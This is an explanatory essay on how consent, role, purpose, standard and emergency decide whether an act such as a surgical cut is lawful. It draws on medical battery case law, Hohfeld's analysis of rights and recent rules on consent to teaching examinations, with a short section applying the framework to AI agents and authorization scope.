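# Representing actions that are permitted or forbidden depending on consent and role

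## How can the same cut be surgery or a crime?

Law and everyday morality often permit or forbid an act because of facts outside the act itself, especially whether the person affected consented and what role the person doing it has. Examples include entering a house, using someone's car and reading someone's letters. The contrast is sharpest in medicine, where doctors every day do things to people that would be serious crimes if other people did them.

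A patient consents to surgery, and the surgeon cuts into the lower right side of the patient's abdomen with a scalpel to reach an inflamed appendix. An attacker with a similar blade makes a cut of the same length and depth in the same place on another person. A camera pointed at the blade and the skin would record no difference between the two cuts.

The legal description of the injury does not distinguish surgery from a crime either. In England and Wales, wounding requires a break in the continuity of the skin, and wounding with intent carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guide for prosecutors, *Offences against the Person, incorporating the Charging Standard*. A surgeon makes such a break intentionally. Prosecutors looking for evidence of intent ask, among other things, whether the suspect selected a particular weapon and planned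 ahead, and surgeons also select their blades and plan their operations.

### Five facts

Whether a cut is surgery or a crime depends on five facts: the patient's consent, the actor's role, the purpose of the act, how well the actor performs it, and the circumstances, such as an emergency. Consent here means a person's agreement that another may do something that would otherwise wrong them. A role is a socially or legally recognised position, such as surgeon, that carries its own permissions and duties.

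One sentence of New York's Penal Law contains all five. It appears in the New York State Senate's *Justification; use of physical force generally* (2014), which lists situations where force that "would otherwise constitute an offense" is lawful. A licensed physician, or someone working under a physician's direction, may use force to give a recognised form of treatment that the physician reasonably believes will promote the patient's health, if the patient consents. If the patient is under eighteen or incompetent to decide, a parent or guardian consents instead. In an emergency, the physician may proceed without consent after reasonably concluding that nobody able to give it can be reached, and that a reasonable person who cared about the patient's welfare would agree.

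So the rule is more than a checklist on which every box needs a tick. Its structure is roughly:

role AND purpose AND standard AND (consent OR emergency)

The physician's reasonable belief is also enough for some conditions but not others. It is enough that the physician reasonably believes the treatment suits the patient and, in an emergency, that no one competent to consent can be consulted and that a reasonable person would agree. The emergency itself, or the consent where there is no emergency, must actually exist. As worded, the rule does not protect a physician who reasonably but wrongly thinks the patient agreed, though other rules about honest mistakes might.

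Changing one fact while keeping the others fixed shows what that fact contributes. Two cases that differ in this way form a minimal pair, and the appendix operation gives several. If the patient had refused, the same surgeon in the same operating theatre would have no permission to cut. If an impostor with no licence had taken the surgeon's place, the role would be missing. If the surgeon knew the appendix was healthy and operated for the fee, the incision would be the same but the purpose would be fraud. This last case changes more than the purpose, because the patient agreed only to lose a diseased appendix and so the consent is damaged too, which shows that the five facts are distinct but not always independent.

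Circumstances can determine whether doctors may treat a patient without consent. The LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception* justifies such treatment on the grounds that a reasonable person would not want to go without necessary care merely because they were too incapacitated to agree to it. The exception applies only as far as that reasoning does. If the heart of a long-term patient who cannot make decisions suddenly stops, the doctors may act at once. The exception does not cover the same patient's routine care, even though the doctors and the incapacity are the same, so the patient should have a legal guardian.

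Force can also be lawful without consent. The New York list includes teachers keeping discipline, prison officials maintaining order and people responsible for order on a train or bus, none of whom needs the consent of the person they use force on. Their permission comes from their role and purpose, and its limits vary by role. A teacher may never use deadly force, for example, while the person responsible for order on a train may use it only when it reasonably seems necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Anyone may use reasonable force to stop a suicide, whatever their role.

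### Battery, assault and two kinds of liability

The attacker's cut is a battery, which is intentional contact with another person that is harmful or offensive and has no legal justification. Assault, in the strict sense, is causing someone to expect unlawful contact. An attacker who raises a knife in front of the victim commits assault, then commits battery by bringing it down on them. A surgeon who cuts without permission into a patient under general anaesthetic commits battery but not assault, because the patient did not expect the contact.

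Ordinary speech does not distinguish assault from battery, and English criminal practice also blurs the difference. The Crown Prosecution Service treats them as separate offences but tells prosecutors to charge a battery as "assault by beating". Its definition of criminal battery is slightly wider, covering reckless as well as intentional force. Both of its definitions depend on the word "unlawful". Battery is the application of unlawful force. Whether force is unlawful depends on all five facts and cannot be determined by measuring the force alone.

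A battery does not have to injure anyone. According to the Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009), written for health workers in England, touching a patient without valid consent may be battery, whether the touching is major surgery or help with getting dressed. The guide treats consent as valid if the patient gives it voluntarily, has the capacity to decide and has enough information to do so. A patient who goes along with something they do not understand has not given valid consent.

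A battery can lead to civil liability, criminal liability, or both. The person touched can sue in a civil case, usually for money, and the state can bring a criminal case, in which a court may punish the offender. The Department of Health warns that touching a patient without consent may lead to either kind of case, and that the health worker may also have to answer to a professional body.

Section 45 of the Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) protects "every one" who performs a surgical operation for the benefit of the person operated on, if the operator uses reasonable care and skill and if operating is reasonable given the person's health and all the circumstances. It requires no licence and does not mention consent. Canadian surgeons still may not operate on whomever they like, because the section removes only criminal responsibility, which leaves open a civil claim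 by the patient, and a clear refusal is arguably among the circumstances that bear on whether the operation was reasonable. New York's legislature set out to protect the same surgeon but chose different conditions. Its standard is whether the form of treatment is recognised, while Canada's is how carefully and skilfully the surgeon carried it out.

Consent also becomes a weaker defence as the injury gets worse. In England, consent alone is a defence to battery, but for more serious harm there must also be a reason that the law accepts, and the best-known example is proper medical treatment.

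### Claims, liberties and powers

A patient's right not to be cut and a surgeon's right to operate are different kinds of thing, though calling both "rights" makes them sound like rivals. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1913) complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several distinct relations between people and drew bad conclusions as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005, revised 2025) restates Hohfeld's relations as exact definitions, and three of these relations matter most here.

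- A has a *claim* that B do something exactly when B owes A a duty to do it. The patient has a claim that the surgeon not cut, which is to say that the surgeon owes the patient a duty not to.
- A has a *liberty* to do something exactly when A has no duty to refrain from it. A surgeon whose patient has agreed to the operation is at liberty, as far as that patient is concerned, to make the cut.
- A has a *power* exactly when A can change these relations, whether A's own or someone else's. By agreeing to the operation, the patient turns the surgeon's duty into a liberty.

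Hohfeld's own word for a liberty was "privilege", with "liberty" as its closest synonym. The plainer word will do.

Under these definitions, before the patient consents to the operation, they have a claim against everyone, and everyone, including the surgeon, has a duty not to cut them. When the patient consents, the surgeon's duty disappears for this operation, but everyone else's remains, whether they are a hospital porter, a visitor or an attacker. Consent changes the relation between the patient and the surgeon, even though the physical act of cutting is the same.

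A liberty permits someone to act but does not oblige others to let them. Hohfeld imagines the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, without promising not to interfere. He wrongs nobody by eating it, but the owners may still hold on to the dish without wronging him. The surgeon is in a similar position. The patient's consent makes the cut permissible but gives the surgeon no claim that the patient lie still, so a patient who changes their mind and gets off the table does the surgeon no wrong.

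The same analysis explains why role and consent are separate facts. A licence to perform surgery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, gives its holder a liberty to engage in the licensed activity. But the public authority that issues the licence ordinarily cannot waive each patient's claim, so the surgeon needs permission from both the authority and the patient. The hospital's manager cannot supply the patient's permission by ordering the operation. The patient has what Hohfeld called an immunity against the manager, meaning that the manager lacks the power to alter the patient's claim.

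### The same problem in software

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, deleting files, spending money and testing computer systems. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Whether any of these actions is proper or wrongful depends on who allowed it. For example, an agent may delete a folder if the owner asked for it, but the same command is wrongful if the owner did not.

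A company that wants to know whether outsiders can break into its server may hire someone to try. The tester looks for open network ports, guesses passwords and, once inside, copies a file as proof. A data thief may do all of that too, and the commands and the server's replies could match character for character. The tester's break-in is a test because the company agreed to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a computer as its example of property, and its analysis applies here. The owner has a claim that others not use the computer, and the power to waive that claim. Other people have no power to waive it. The owner's liberty to use the computer does not include using it to hack into someone else's.

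Most of the five facts apply easily to a test of a server's security. The owner's agreement is the consent, and the hired tester has a role that a stranger lacks. The purpose is to find weaknesses and report them. A tester who carelessly crashes the server has fallen below the standard. The circumstances include the hours the owner agreed to. A counterpart to the unconscious patient is harder to find, because a stranger who wants to warn the owner of a badly protected server can usually write to the owner instead of breaking in.

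An agent can mistake an instruction or access for permission. Suppose a principal tells its agent to test a competitor's server. The principal can direct the agent, but has no more power to waive the competitor's claim than the hospital manager had to waive the patient's. Access can mislead the agent because being able to do something differs from being allowed to do it. Hohfeld observed that "power" may mean the capacity to do a thing or the legal power to change people's rights, and that the two are fundamentally different. An agent with the server's password has the capacity to enter, but its authorization scope, meaning what its principal has allowed it to do, may be much narrower than what it is technically able to do. Researchers can test whether agents stay within that scope.

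A rule that sorted commands by their text alone would have to block both the test and the break-in or allow both. What must an agent represent besides the physical action to tell the two cases apart?

Listing the right facts is only part of an answer, because an agent seldom observes those facts directly. Hohfeld separated operative facts, which change the legal relations between people, from evidential facts, which only give some ground for inferring other facts. In his example, handing over a written contract in January helps to create an obligation, while producing the same paper in court months later helps to prove what happened in January. A signed consent form is also evidence. The patient's agreement freed the surgeon to cut, and the form is a reason to believe that the patient agreed. Some operative facts are negative. For the contract to bind, it must be true that neither side deceived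 the other about anything important and that nobody withdrew the offer before it was accepted. An agent that reads "the owner has approved this test" in a message likewise has only evidence of approval. The message would read the same if the owner had approved a test of a different server, or had approved this one and then changed their mind.

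## What does a patient's consent permit, and what may be done without it?

A patient consents to something specific, and courts have had to decide how narrowly to read that consent. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a classic American example, the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had agreed to an operation on one ear but whose surgeon operated on the other.

### The wrong ear

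Anna Mohr consulted Cornelius Williams, an ear specialist in St. Paul, about trouble with her right ear. He found a large hole in the eardrum and a polyp in the middle ear, and he thought some of the small bones there were probably diseased. He looked at her left ear too, but foreign matter blocked his view, so he could not complete a diagnosis. He advised an operation to remove the polyp and the diseased bones from the right ear. Mohr got other medical advice, saw Williams once or twice more and agreed to the operation. Nobody had told her that anything was wrong with the left ear.

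Once Mohr was unconscious, Williams examined her left ear thoroughly and found it worse than the right, with dead bone in the inner wall. The right ear was in better condition than he had expected. He called over a Dr. Davis, who was there at Mohr's request and confirmed the diagnosis. Williams then operated on the left ear, removing part of the eardrum and scraping away the diseased part of the inner wall. The judges described the operation as skilful and in every way successful. Mohr said it had greatly impaired her hearing, and she sued for assault and battery.

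Williams argued that Davis had in effect consented for Mohr, since Davis knew about the left ear and did not object. The judges saw no sign that Mohr had authorized Davis to consent for her. She had wanted him there because the anaesthetic frightened her. Williams also argued that the left ear was an emergency, so he needed no express consent. But Mohr had never had any particular trouble with that ear, and the judges left it to a jury to decide whether it needed an immediate operation.

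The surgeon's remaining argument was that he had not committed a battery, because he had meant no harm, made no mistake and treated a real disease. The judges thought this "not without merit" but rejected it. In their view, a patient who agrees to an operation in effect makes a contract, which authorises the physician to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Any operation beyond that is unlawful, however skilled the surgeon. Mohr did not have to prove an unlawful intent, as a prosecutor would have, because the claim was civil.

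Skill and good faith did affect the damages. The jury had awarded Mohr $14,322.50, which the trial judge thought excessive, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld his order for a new trial. It added that any damages should reflect the extent of the injury, the illness that Williams was trying to cure, the benefit of the operation and his good faith. The second jury awarded $3,500, but the trial judge gave judgment for Williams anyway, apparently because he thought the evidence proved an emergency. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Mohr v. Williams* (1906), pointing out that Williams had noticed an obstruction in the left ear and then done nothing about it for nearly three weeks. The court also corrected its earlier assumption that Davis was Mohr's family physician. He had treated her sister, and he had come only to guard against the effects of the anaesthetic. The court left Williams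 free to ask the trial court for another trial, so Mohr could still lose the second award.

Mohr therefore consented to an act under a description, roughly "Williams removes the polyp and diseased bones from the right ear", and not to surgery on her body in general, or even on her ears. The operation on her left ear fell outside that consent, even though Williams was the surgeon she had agreed to, he acted for her health, the operation was of much the same kind, and the left ear needed it more. The scope of a consent is the set of acts, actors, purposes and conditions it covers.

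A description of an operation leaves out most of what a surgeon does. Mohr did not choose the instruments or the order of the steps, and the judges said that methods of treatment belong almost entirely to the physician's judgement. So the scope of consent fixes some details, such as which ear, and the surgeon's role covers others. The judgment gives no general test for telling them apart. A surgeon may, however, extend an agreed operation to deal with an unexpected condition discovered during it, if that condition would endanger the patient's life or health. Williams could not rely on this, because he discovered the disease by separately examining an ear that was not part of the agreed operation.

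### The right to refuse

Mohr had said nothing about her left ear, but Mary Schloendorff, by her own account, had forbidden her operation. Her case, *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), reached the Court of Appeals of New York. She had entered the hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder. Doctors found a lump and said they could identify it only by examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination but told the house physician not to operate. While she was unconscious, surgeons removed a tumour. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers. The two doctors and many of the nurses contradicted her, but the trial judge had ordered a verdict for the hospital, so the appeal judges had to assume that her story was true.

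Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the opinion, said that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". A surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, used loosely to include battery, and must pay damages, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and the surgeon has to operate before anyone can obtain consent. Cardozo classed the wrong as trespass, a direct interference with the patient's body, rather than negligence, a failure to take proper care.

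Schloendorff nevertheless lost. She had sued the hospital, a charity, and New York's courts did not hold charitable hospitals liable for negligent treatment by their doctors. One reason they gave was that patients who accept charity waive such claims. Cardozo held that this reason could not apply to her, because she had agreed to be a patient only for the examination. But he still found the hospital not liable, because the surgeons were independent professionals rather than its servants, and the wrong was therefore theirs alone.

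On the night before the operation, she repeatedly told a nurse that she had come only for an examination, and the nurse said that she understood. She told the same thing to the doctor who gave her the gas, and he assured her that if so, nothing else would be done. Neither of them operated, and a clear refusal given to such staff may not reach the surgeon. Cardozo thought that the nurse had no reason to suspect that a distinguished surgeon would defy a patient's wishes, and so no duty to report the conversation. He allowed that a patient's struggles or outcries might put a hospital on notice.

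### Undisclosed risks

Unlike Mohr and Schloendorff, John Reibl had agreed to the operation he received. His surgeon, Robert Hughes, competently performed the operation, which was meant to clear an artery, but Reibl suffered a massive stroke that left him paralysed and impotent. Reibl knew that surgery carried some risk but had understood that going without it was riskier. He was about eighteen months away from earning a lifetime pension, and he said that if he had known the real risk, he would have waited until he had earned it, even if that meant a shorter life.

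In *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the trial judge was right to find Dr. Hughes liable in negligence but wrong to find him liable in battery as well. Outside emergencies, a doctor commits battery by treating a patient who gave no consent at all, or by going beyond the consent given. Failing to mention a risk of the agreed operation, however serious, is normally negligence. *Legal Liability In Informed Consent Cases* (McGivern and Ivolgina, 2013) treats this decision and *Hopp v. Lepp*, from the same year, as having settled the question for Canada.

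The rule fits what happened in *Mohr*. If consent attaches to a described act, Reibl consented to what Hughes did, because he knew which operation it was. The stroke was a possible result of that act, and Hughes's failure was in the advice he gave. But an act is not always easy to separate from its results. If an operation is certain to leave a patient deaf, a surgeon who calls it only "an ear operation" has arguably not described it.

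To prove battery, Mohr did not need to show that Williams had operated badly, or that she would have refused if asked. But a patient who complains of an undisclosed risk has to show that knowing about it would have changed the decision. The Canadian court asked what a reasonable person would have decided in the patient's position, which includes facts such as an approaching pension. A patient who would have accepted the risk anyway has no claim for the nondisclosure, even if the risk then comes about.

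If a surgeon lies to obtain a patient's agreement, the agreement may be a vitiated consent, meaning an apparent agreement that has no legal effect because of fraud, force or incapacity. The case is then one of battery, as if the surgeon had never asked. Lies about a practitioner's qualifications raise further difficulties.

Later judges have not always kept to this division. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a blood transfusion case, the Ontario Court of Appeal wrote that a doctor who omits the information needed for informed consent is liable in battery, even if the treatment was skilful and helped the patient. Read literally, this would undo much of *Reibl*, which the same judgment cites with approval. The passage makes better sense if it applies only to patients who do not know what will be done to them, and the decision in *Malette* did not depend on it.

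### What makes consent valid

Under the Department of Health's guide for England, consent is valid only if the patient has the capacity to give it, gives it voluntarily and has enough information. Patients must also remain free to change their minds.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision in question. For treatment decisions, the Ontario Court of Appeal describes it as the ability to understand the necessary medical facts and weigh them against one's own circumstances. Capacity does not require good judgement. A competent adult may refuse treatment for reasons that doctors and most other people think foolish, even at the risk of death.

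Consent is voluntary if it is the patient's own decision, free of force or undue pressure. Such pressure can come from relatives and religious communities as well as from doctors, and the signed form usually doesn't show it.

According to *Informed consent and the disclosure of risks of treatment*, an abstract on the 1980 Canadian cases, a doctor must disclose the nature and gravity of the treatment, any material risks and any special or unusual risks, and must reasonably answer the patient's specific questions. Medical opinion alone does not settle what the doctor should have disclosed. In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the largest public health insurance programmes and sets conditions for hospitals that take part in them. Its *Revisions and clarifications to Hospital Interpretive Guidelines for Informed Consent* (2024) explains that a material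 risk may be likely but minor, or very unlikely but severe.

The same memo sets out what a consent form must contain at a minimum:

- the name of the hospital
- the specific procedure
- the practitioner responsible for it
- a statement that someone explained the procedure to the patient or the patient's representative, including its expected benefits, its material risks and the alternatives
- the signature of the patient or representative
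- the date and time of the signature

Much of this records the scope of the consent, meaning what will be done, where and by whom. The explanation relates to whether the patient was informed. None of the required items directly shows that the patient had capacity or was free from pressure, and a dated signature cannot show that the patient still agrees.

Under the Department of Health's guide, a patient with capacity may withdraw consent at any time, even during a procedure. If stopping would endanger the patient's life, the practitioner may be entitled to continue until the danger has passed. In Hohfeld's terms, a patient who consents turns the surgeon's duty not to operate into a liberty to operate, and keeps the power to restore the duty. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot use that power, so the surgeon has to act on what the patient said beforehand.

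### When nobody can ask the patient

Some patients arrive unconscious, having said nothing. The Ontario Court of Appeal adopts a list of requirements from an American textbook on torts, which are civil wrongs. As under New York's statute, neither the patient nor an authorised substitute can be in a position to decide, and a reasonable person would have to consent. The list adds that waiting must appear to risk death or serious injury, and that this particular patient would probably agree. Combined with the ordinary rule, and leaving aside the surgeon's role and standard of care, that gives:

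valid consent covering the act OR (patient unable to decide AND no authorised substitute available AND dangerous to wait AND patient would probably agree)

Judges have explained the second half of this rule in two ways. Some treat the patient's consent as implied. Others hold that the doctor acts without consent but is justified by necessity. The Ontario judges preferred necessity, which is the clearer account because it doesn't require pretending that an unconscious person agreed to something.

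An emergency also changes the default rule, which is what people should assume when they know nothing about consent. Surgery is normally forbidden unless the patient permits it, but when an unconscious patient will die without treatment, the treatment is permitted unless the patient has refused it. This permission ends when the danger does, so it does not cover routine care. It also does not apply if the doctor has good reason to think that the patient would refuse. It is hard to say which refusals count.

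### Two refusals of blood

Cindy Werth belonged to the Jehovah's Witnesses, who regard blood transfusion as a sin. In 1986, about two months before her twins were due, she signed a hospital form refusing transfusions. Her husband Donald signed another when she was admitted. After the birth she kept bleeding, and Dr. Cheryl Parsons proposed a minor operation to scrape the lining of her womb.

Parsons asked the couple about blood before the operation, and all three remembered the conversation differently. Cindy recalled Donald saying that he did not want her to have blood but did not want her to die either, and that they wanted the alternative treatment. Donald testified that his answer was no blood even if she was going to die, and that Cindy felt the same. He added that Parsons had asked jokingly and then assured them the operation was routine. Parsons remembered Donald as "wishy-washy".

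Cindy continued to bleed under the anaesthetic, and her blood pressure fell quickly. Michael Taylor, an anaesthesiologist, decided that she needed a transfusion to survive. Parsons told him that she was a Jehovah's Witness, and he replied with something like "that may be, but she needs the blood". He thought it would be foolhardy to wake her, and he did not consult Donald, who he thought could neither give nor deny permission. Cindy survived and sued Taylor for battery.

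In *Werth v. Taylor* (1991), the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of Cindy Werth's claim without a trial. The court accepted that a competent adult may refuse even lifesaving treatment. But Cindy had refused blood while expecting a birth and then a routine procedure, when death did not seem a real possibility. The court therefore held that her refusals were neither informed nor contemporaneous (made at the time of the crisis), and that only a refusal that was both could override the medical need. It called its holding "narrow".

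The requirement that a refusal be informed has some force. Someone who refuses blood before a routine operation, after being told that she won't need it, may not have decided what to do if the alternative is death. Still, Donald testified that they had answered that question, and a jury might have believed him. The requirement that a refusal be contemporaneous is harder to defend. An unconscious patient can never meet it, so nobody could refuse emergency treatment in advance. It also treats consent and refusal differently. Surgeons rely every day on consent given before the anaesthetic, but under this rule a refusal from the same conversation may expire when the patient falls asleep and the emergency begins. The Michigan judges took the requirement from a Pennsylvania case in which parents had refused blood for their unconscious adult son. That court was weighing other people's beliefs about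 what the patient wanted, whereas Cindy Werth had signed the form herself.

A year earlier, the Ontario Court of Appeal had reached the opposite result. Georgette Malette arrived at a hospital unconscious after a road accident in 1979. A nurse found a signed card in her purse that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood "under any circumstances". The card was undated and unwitnessed, but it acknowledged the implications of refusing blood and listed the substitutes she would accept. Dr. David Shulman knew about the card but gave her blood when her condition became critical. About three hours after he began, her daughter arrived and objected, but he continued. Malette recovered well. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and with good intentions and might have saved her life, but still awarded her $20,000 for battery, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award.

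Shulman doubted the card because Malette might have changed her religion, signed under pressure from her family or not understood the risks. He also thought he might have persuaded her to change her mind if she had been awake. The judges replied that he had no evidence for any of this. If there had been real evidence that the card did not express her wishes, he could have treated her like any other emergency patient. Without it, he had to follow the card, which she carried to give her instructions for when she could not speak.

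The two cases differ partly in their facts, since Malette's card plainly covered a threat to her life and Werth's refusals arguably did not. But the Michigan court also resolved doubt about an earlier refusal in favour of treatment, while the Ontario court let a clear refusal stand until there was evidence against it. Both approaches risk an irreversible error. A doctor who follows the Michigan rule may force a transfusion on someone who regards it as a spiritual catastrophe, and one who follows the Ontario rule may let someone die who would have changed their mind. The Ontario approach seems better suited to a rule that depends on what the patient would have wanted, at least where the refusal is specific.

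### Teaching examinations

Medical students have long practised pelvic and other intimate examinations on patients anaesthetised for surgery. Like Malette, these patients cannot answer. But the student's lesson can wait, and the hospital could have asked the patient beforehand. Neither reason for changing the default rule applies, so the examination remains forbidden unless the patient permits it.

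Doctors who defended the practice often argued that patients implicitly agree to it by choosing a teaching hospital, or that consent to one gynaecological procedure covers related examinations. The first argument assumes that patients know about the practice, which is doubtful if nobody tells them. The second is close to Williams's unsuccessful argument in 1905 that consent to an operation on one ear should cover a similar operation on the other.

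On 1 April 2024, CMS told the state agencies that inspect hospitals to look for consent to these examinations. In its memo, CMS acknowledges that students need the skill, but treats the patient's permission as essential to informed consent and necessary for compliance with federal conditions. Under the revised guidance, a hospital's policy and a well-designed consent form should cover whether students, residents or other practitioners will perform important parts of the surgery, or will carry out examinations or invasive procedures for training, including breast, pelvic, prostate and rectal examinations. Hospitals that do not obtain written consent risk their federal funding, according to Science News' *Pelvic exams at hospitals require written consent, new U.S. guidelines say*.

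The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) asked CMS whether the guidance affected urgent care, and reported in *Updated CMS Guidance on Informed Consent Does Not Apply to Emergency Care* that the process for examinations an emergency patient clinically needs had not changed. A doctor may therefore examine an unconscious accident victim for internal injuries, but a student may not repeat the examination for practice.

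*Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A-Hospitals* (2024) added the guidance to CMS's hospital manual, effective 19 April 2024. CMS has since updated the same part of the manual, including in September 2025 and through *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), whose summary deals with psychiatric hospitals and inspection procedures. CMS still had the 2024 memo on its website in July 2026.

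State legislatures have gone further. *2025 Wisconsin Act 22* requires hospitals to obtain written consent before a pelvic examination that is solely for education if the patient is under general anaesthetic or otherwise unconscious. State representative Lisa Subeck said in a statement, published by WisBusiness as *Rep. Subeck*, that 28 other states had similar protections. The word "solely" may exclude examinations that both inform the surgeon and teach a student.

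The Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Enrolled Act No. 90* (2026), in force since 1 July 2026, is more detailed. It covers pelvic, prostate and rectal examinations of sedated, anaesthetised or unconscious patients, though not the breast examinations in the federal guidance. Nobody may perform one unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The patient, or a guardian or health care representative, has given written informed consent to the examination in advance.
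- The examination is within the care ordered for the patient's operation or diagnostic examination, and there is informed consent to it.
- There is a medical emergency and the examination is immediately necessary to diagnose or treat the patient.
- A court has ordered the examination to collect evidence.

Consent under the first condition must normally be on a separate document that describes the examination, states its purpose, names the person who will perform or supervise it, and discloses whether a student will perform or observe it. The patient can refuse the examination altogether, or accept it and refuse the student, so Indiana treats the act and the actor as separate choices. Refusing must not affect the operation the patient came for, because a patient who feared losing it could hardly refuse freely. Achenbach and Long (2026), two lawyers who advise health care providers, warn that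 violations may count against a practitioner's licence.

Students in the operating theatre may not know what a patient's consent permits. McCay's *Consent in question as students face the regulator* describes Australian medical students who examined an unconscious patient because their supervising surgeon told them to. The examination was not part of the operation, and a nurse asked whether the patient had agreed to it. In the disciplinary process that followed, the students had to explain why they had not asked this themselves. Their university took no action against them.

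McCay is a lawyer at an organisation that defends doctors and students, and his account is sympathetic to them. The students could not ask the patient, did not know what anyone had told the patient, depended on the supervisor and had perhaps seconds to decide. Even so, he advises students to seek clarification when they have reason to think nobody obtained consent. He explains that ordinary consent to an operation may cover a student who holds equipment or does some part of the procedure, but not an examination done only to teach. The surgeon's instruction does not replace the patient's consent, because the surgeon cannot waive the patient's claim any more than the hospital manager could. In 1914 Cardozo excused a nurse for trusting that an eminent surgeon would respect a patient's wishes, but medical students can no longer count on that excuse.

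### Everyday contact

Bumping into someone on a crowded train does not require the kind of consent that surgery does. The judges in *Mohr v. Williams* made an exception for touching "in the spirit of pleasantry", but that does not cover a stranger's elbow on a train. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Assault and Battery*, gives a more general test. Contact that does no harm is offensive only "if it offends a reasonable sense of personal dignity", so an ordinary bump is not a battery even if the passenger is unusually sensitive.

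According to Trellis' *Medical Battery in New York*, lack of consent helps show that a contact was offensive in New York, but is not enough to prove it. But the courts there hold a doctor liable for battery if they perform a medical procedure without any consent, except in an emergency.

The English judgment *Collins v. Wilcock* (1984) addresses why ordinary jostling is not battery. Judges used to explain that people who go out in public impliedly consent to being bumped in shops, stations and busy streets. Robert Goff, who wrote the main opinion, preferred a general exception for physical contact that is acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life. The two explanations give different results if a passenger announces on entering a packed train that nobody may touch them. Implied consent would seem to end with the announcement, and every later bump would be a battery. Under Goff's exception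 the announcement changes little, because the other passengers never needed consent for unavoidable contact.

The exception covers only as much contact as daily life calls for. Someone may tap a stranger on the shoulder to get their attention, but the exception might not cover further taps once the stranger has plainly ignored the first. In *Collins*, a police officer who was not making an arrest committed a battery by taking hold of a woman's arm to stop her from walking away.

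## When is consent not enough to make a cut lawful?

Passengers on a packed train are allowed to bump into people who never agreed to it, but an English court can convict someone of inflicting a more serious injury even if the other person asked for it.

### "No good reason"

The rule goes back to a street fight, which the House of Lords recounted in *R v Brown* (1993). Two youths, aged 18 and 17, quarrelled and agreed to settle it with their fists. One came away with a bleeding nose and a bruised face. A jury acquitted the other, and the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal whether agreeing to fight in public could be a defence. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 6 of 1980)*, Lord Lane answered that it could not. He said people act against the public interest when they cause each other actual bodily harm "for no good reason", whether in public or in private. He added that he was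 not casting doubt on properly conducted sports, reasonable surgery, the lawful punishment of children or dangerous exhibitions.

Actual bodily harm is any hurt that interferes with a person's health or comfort and is more than "transient and trifling". This is a low threshold, and any operation that cuts through the skin is well above it. Many operations also amount to grievous bodily harm, which means really serious harm.

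The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, adopted Lord Lane's rule in *Brown* by three votes to two. A group of men had injured willing partners during sado-masochistic sex in private. Tan (1993) reports in *Law Report* that none of the injuries was permanent or needed medical attention, that nobody complained, and that the police found out by chance. The men pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled that consent was no defence, then appealed against that ruling.

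Lord Templeman, in the majority, said that earlier judges had accepted consent as a defence to causing bodily harm only in the course of certain lawful activities, such as surgery, ritual circumcision, tattooing, ear-piercing and boxing. The majority refused to add sado-masochism to the list, citing the danger of serious injury and infection and the possible corruption of young men. Templeman dismissed the argument that people may do what they please with their own bodies, calling it a "slogan".

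The rule for intentional harm is therefore roughly:

- less than actual bodily harm: consent
- actual bodily harm or worse: consent AND accepted activity AND properly carried out

A parent may supply the consent for a child, and in an emergency a doctor may act without it.

### A category of its own

Later judges have relied on Lord Mustill's explanation of why surgery is lawful, although he dissented in *Brown*. He thought that in many cases where people agree to be hurt, consent was "one, but only one, of the elements which make the act legitimate". He was at first attracted to a scheme that would rank all bodily harm from a trifling touch to killing, find the level at which consent stops being a defence, and then list the exceptions. He gave this up because people do not ordinarily agree to be hurt, so nearly every case in which they do is an exception of some kind.

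Mustill argued that consent alone cannot make surgery lawful, because much of surgery does far more damage than consent could excuse. A surgeon still needs the patient's consent, or an emergency that takes its place, but Mustill concluded that the cut is lawful because "proper medical treatment" is "in a category of its own". The rule that proper medical treatment is lawful despite such harm is called the medical exception.

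This explanation is rather thin, because it names the category without saying what puts a treatment in it, beyond a reference elsewhere in Mustill's opinion to "good medical practice". But it does show that the surgeon needs more than the patient's permission. In Hohfeld's terms, the patient has the power to waive their own claim not to be cut, but not the duty that the criminal law imposes on everyone. Templeman quoted a judge in an 1882 prize-fight case who made the same point, saying that a man who agrees to be hit "may compromise his own civil rights, but he cannot compromise the public interests".

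Mustill's disagreement with the majority was largely about where to start. The majority assumed that causing bodily harm is a crime unless there is a good reason to exempt it, and found none. Mustill asked whether there was a good reason to treat what the men did as a crime of violence. He admitted that if he had started where the majority did, he would have reached a similar conclusion, because he thought only Parliament should create a new exemption. Starting from his own question, he did not think the dangers justified a conviction. The prosecution had offered no evidence of how serious they were, and if an encounter ended in grave injury, the ordinary law could punish whoever was responsible.

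Lord Slynn, the other dissenter, would have drawn the line higher, making consent a defence to anything short of grievous bodily harm. This fits the facts of *Brown* better than the majority's view does, given that a boxer may lawfully try to knock an opponent unconscious. But the law would still need a medical exception, because neither dissenter would have let consent alone excuse really serious harm, and a surgeon who removes a kidney causes such harm.

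The men in *Brown* took their case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 1997. Parliament has since put much the same rule about sexual gratification into the Domestic Abuse Act 2021.

### The tattooist

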